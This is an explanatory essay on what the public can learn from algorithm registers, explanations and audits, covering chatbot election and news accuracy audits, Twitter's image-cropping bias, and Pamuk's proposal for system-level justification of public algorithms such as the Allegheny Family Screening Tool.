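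## What the public learns from disclosures and audits

Large numbers of people can sometimes change a system that makes decisions about them by voting, campaigning, complaining or switching to another product, though one person seldom can. To do so sensibly, they have to understand something about the system, and "understanding" can mean several things.

### Three kinds of public understanding

The city that scores benefit claims for fraud can serve as an example again.

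| What people understand | In the city's case | What can supply it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| That a system is in use | Software scores every claimant | A register entry, a line in a letter, a news story |
| How well it works, and for whom | Of 1,000 people flagged, 850 had done nothing wrong | An audit, or published monitoring results |
| Whether anyone should use it at all | Whether catching 150 fraudsters justifies investigating 850 honest people | Argument about aims, costs and alternatives, informed by facts |

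The word "transparency" covers all of these, which causes confusion. *State of the Evidence* (Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido, 2023) collects definitions of algorithmic transparency from the research. One requires only that people learn a system is in use, so that they can demand answers about it. Another requires that they have "knowledge sufficient to approve or disapprove of the algorithm's performance". A register could easily meet the first definition without meeting the second.

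People can acquire these kinds of understanding in any order. Some critics of police facial recognition, for example, would object to it however accurate it was. Someone can also read that a hiring game has an impact ratio of 0.96 and still not know whether a game should decide who gets an interview. An audit can help with that question if the auditor compares the tool with the alternative, such as recruiters working without it, but few of the audits described so far made this comparison.

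### Comprehension and trust

Publicly available information may still inform hardly anyone. *The AI Transparency Cycle* (2023), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, gives the example of technology companies' privacy statements that run to well over 10,000 words.

There is little evidence on who reads public algorithm registers. Visitor numbers alone wouldn't show how valuable the registers are, since one competent reader can be enough to make a register useful. Valderrama and colleagues found that the effects of algorithmic transparency were still unclear from the research as a whole.

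Researchers know more about explanations, though much of the work measures trust. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2022), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen of Utrecht University gave people two invented cases to read, one about a refused visa and one about suspected welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased their trust more than making the algorithm accessible did, but the effects were inconsistent across the two cases. More trust is good only if the decision deserved it, and this design can't show whether readers would have noticed a bad decision.

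In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people use it. In a series of experiments, about 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some could see how the model calculated its answer, while others saw only the answer. People who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates. But they were no better at following its advice when they should have, and seeing the workings made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded participants.

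These participants were estimating prices, so they had less reason to concentrate than someone contesting a decision about their own benefits would have. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that a person who can follow a model can also catch its errors.

The same distinction applies to audit seals. Suppose 60% of applicants trust a hiring tool, and a seal raises this to 75%. If the increase is the same whether the tool passed a demanding audit or a weak one, the seal has raised trust without helping applicants tell good tools from bad ones. A useful seal would widen the difference in trust between the two. An experiment that tests only one tool can't show whether a seal does this.

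### Chatbots and voting questions

Two audits of chatbots were aimed directly at the public. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report one of them, which concerned the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The non-profit commissioned the audit from a consultancy, Dewey Digital, which put questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The wording came from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the questions were ones that people really type. They covered the voting rules and the candidates in 63 close races. Dewey Digital had collected 151,872 answers by late October.

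In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. The overall error rate is a poor guide to most individual products. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If each product answered equally many questions, the other four averaged only about 7%.

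When Dewey Digital asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the replies were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

The non-profit's announcement doesn't give the size of the October sample, so a reader can't work out how uncertain these error rates are.

Other groups got very different figures. Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026) reports a study that found fault with nearly a third of the answers. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) describes two rounds of tests, and the researchers found no factual errors in the second.

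| Test | Products | What counted as a fault | Share of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States United, September and October 2025 | ChatGPT; Google AI | A factual error that researchers could verify | 8.2%; 6.9% |
| States United, January and February 2026 | The same | The same | 0% |
| Study reported by Nix, September 2026 | Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude | Incomplete or outdated | Nearly a third |
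| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, October 2026 | Seven products | Outdated, or wrong on a stated fact | 13.9% |

Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as a fault. States United's researchers found no errors in early 2026, but they also found that ChatGPT left declared candidates out of 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. If they had counted omissions as faults, the same answers would have produced a much worse headline. Results also depend on which questions are asked. ISD, which put 400 prompts to each of six models, chose its ten states partly because some had recently changed their election rules. This helps to find faults but makes the results a poor estimate of how often an average voter meets one.

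The 0% needs a further qualification. In early February, partway through the second round, Google began to answer many election questions with only a list of links. At least 79 of the 402 answers in that round had no text written by Google, so they could hardly contain a factual error. Before the change, 55.6% of Google's summaries mentioned the state's official election site, but none of its answers did afterwards. When the researchers asked Google's AI the reason for the change, its reply mentioned accuracy and making search more profitable, but a chatbot's reply is weak evidence of its owner's motives.

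The test results are consistent enough that voters have reason to check any date or deadline on their state's election website, and Spanish speakers have a particular reason to go there directly. Voters can't count on the chatbot to send them there, since ChatGPT mentioned such a site in only 39.4% of its answers. Links also help only people who open them, and Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through.

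The results are a less reliable guide for choosing a different chatbot, because a company can change its product within days. The October figures also came out eight days before the election, when it was too late to register to vote in states such as Texas and Arizona.

Voters could not have learned any of this from a company's own disclosures. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published 12 days before the test results, draws on an analysis of 250,000 conversations. About 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. These figures can help researchers decide which questions to test, but they don't measure how often the answers are right, which is what voters need to know.

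Companies can use audit results faster than voters can, if they want to. In 2024 the non-profit AlgorithmWatch tested models from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI on questions about three German state elections. It reported the faults it found in answers about the two elections on 1 September, then checked answers about the third, held on 22 September, and found that only Microsoft's had changed.

### Chatbots and the news

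The other public audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), tested answers about current affairs. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, produced it with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. One question, according to the German broadcaster DW, was "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" The journalists judged whether each answer was accurate, credited its sources properly, separated opinion from fact and gave enough context.

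The EBU reports that 45% of the AI answers reviewed had at least one significant problem. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31% of the answers, and 20% had major accuracy errors. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other product, mostly because of its sourcing.

This was the second round, after a smaller study the BBC ran on its own in early 2025. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds, according to a comparison by the EBU and BBC. The EBU wanted to repeat the exercise regularly, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows it was still citing the October 2025 figures in July 2026. Companies have since replaced the models behind all four products, so 45% is not a reliable figure for a chatbot's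 error rate today.

The raters also had an interest in the result. They work for broadcasters whose reporting the chatbots summarise, and those broadcasters want governments to regulate AI companies. The raters may be the best at recognising a distorted news story, but they may also call a fault "significant" when an ordinary reader would consider it minor. They rated only chatbots, so we don't know how a hurried newspaper summary would have scored.

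Readers of the news learn from the audit that a citation in a chatbot's answer may not support the sentence next to it, so they should open the article before repeating a surprising claim. They don't learn which of today's answers are wrong. The results are more useful to editors and regulators because they show which company to question and about what, and because companies can work on poor sourcing.

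### Faults that users find together

A small team chose the questions in both chatbot audits, but ordinary users sometimes audit systems themselves. One person notices something odd, others try the same thing, and they compare what they see.

In September 2020 Twitter users noticed that the software that cropped photographs for previews seemed to select white faces more often. They tested this by posting tall images with a white person at one end and a Black person at the other, such as Senator Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama, to see which person appeared in the preview. Twitter said it had checked the software for bias before release and found none. It then ran a larger test, and in May 2021 reported a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people and 8% in favour of women. Twitter largely stopped cropping photographs automatically.

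Users can find such faults because they are numerous and have knowledge and habits that no test team shares. A voter knows that her polling place has moved. A Spanish speaker in Nevada asks questions that an English-speaking auditor would not think of. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes research by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III on how chatbots answer different people. The researchers said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. But if answers do vary by user, an auditor with a single account will miss faults that only other people see.

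User reports are much less reliable as a measure of how common a fault is. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers each in English and Spanish, and 500 in each language are faulty. If English speakers report one fault in 50 and Spanish speakers report one in 250, there will be ten English reports and two Spanish ones. The English version will look five times worse, although both have the same fault rate. People who post examples online also tend to choose the most striking ones. The first Twitter posts suggested a far stronger preference than 4%.

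Users also can't report a fault they don't recognise. In 2024 a panel of testers found Meta's Llama 2 claiming that Californians could vote by text message, which nobody in the United States can do, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. The testers knew the rule, but a voter who believed the answer would have had no reason to report it, so users may be least likely to report the answers that mislead them most successfully. It makes sense to let users find suspicious behaviour and then have somebody measure it on a random sample, roughly as happened at Twitter.

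### Justifying the whole system

People can't learn from any of these audits whether anyone should use the system. Page Gardner, the founder of Innovating for the Public Good, argues that AI systems that can't get simple facts right shouldn't provide them. The error rates support her argument but don't prove it, because voters without a chatbot might make more mistakes or not vote.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, asks what governments would have to tell citizens before citizens could judge such questions. Pamuk thinks both of the usual answers leave people dependent on somebody else.

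A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have had to be different for her to get another decision. An immigration office might tell her that she would have got her permit with more money in the bank. This helps her get what she wants, but she has to take the advice on trust, and the state gains new power over how she lives. Pamuk imagines parents being told, based on a child-protection algorithm, to move house or have mental health treatment if they want to keep their child. They could hardly refuse, and they would have no way to question whether the advice made sense.

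Technical transparency means disclosing details of the model and how much each input counted. Most people can't interpret these details, so they rely on experts. Officials often can't either, so they hire experts from the companies that build the systems. These unelected experts then gain power over both the public and officials.

Pamuk wants officials to give a "system-level justification". They would have to defend in public what they set the system up to achieve, how and how well the developers trained it to do that, and who gains and loses from it. Unlike a technical explanation, a justification has to appeal to a value. Pamuk thinks citizens should argue over which values apply, as they do with a new budget or a change to welfare benefits. Existing law isn't enough, because an algorithm can create new winners and losers without breaking any rule.

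Pamuk's best evidence is the algorithm that set British A-level grades in 2020. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. In Pamuk's view the algorithm broke no law. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep to past averages, so people could trace the unfair pattern to particular choices by particular officials, two of whom lost their posts. The case is a little too favourable, though, because most people whom an algorithm scores have nothing to compare their score with. Every A-level student could compare her grade with the one she had expected, so people were angry before they heard any justification.

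Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide whether to send an investigator when someone reports that a child may be in danger. The tool calculates a risk score using records from services such as courts, jails, homelessness programmes and mental health care. The county has been unusually open about the tool. It published data and methods, commissioned outside evaluations and an ethics study, and let a researcher watch the screeners at work.

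Experts who used this material reached different conclusions. The tool's designers reported that it reduced racial bias, and an evaluation commissioned by the county found no significant bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the scores, which screeners had reduced by distrusting the scores. A critic argued that the tool discriminates against poor families. Pamuk complains that this debate has taken place mostly among academics, and that county officials have never defended their choices in a forum accessible to the affected families.

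A system-level justification would have to address choices that parents can form a view on without knowing statistics. Suppose that a lower cut-off score would send investigators to 200 more families and find 10 more children in danger. Officials would have to explain why finding those 10 children does or does not justify 190 needless investigations. They would also have to defend using records from public services, which contain more about families who can't afford private ones.

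The best objection is that officials would write the justification, and citizens couldn't check its facts. If the county announced that the tool had made screening fairer, it would be taking a side in the dispute that experts haven't settled. A parent at a public hearing could challenge the county's values but would still need someone to tell her whether the figures of 200 and 10 were correct. So Pamuk's proposal reduces people's dependence on experts less than it appears to.

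Pamuk concedes part of this. She calls transparency instrumental for accountability, and says that her proposal works only with an engaged and critical audience and real ways to punish officials. Her main point still holds, because no audit could have determined how many needless investigations Allegheny's families ought to accept. A county could reasonably have an outside auditor check the figures and officials defend what they did with them. However, Pamuk's version of accountability begins only after the system is running, and a hearing the following year would come late for families that investigators had already visited. She notes that full democratic control would also give the public a say in the design.
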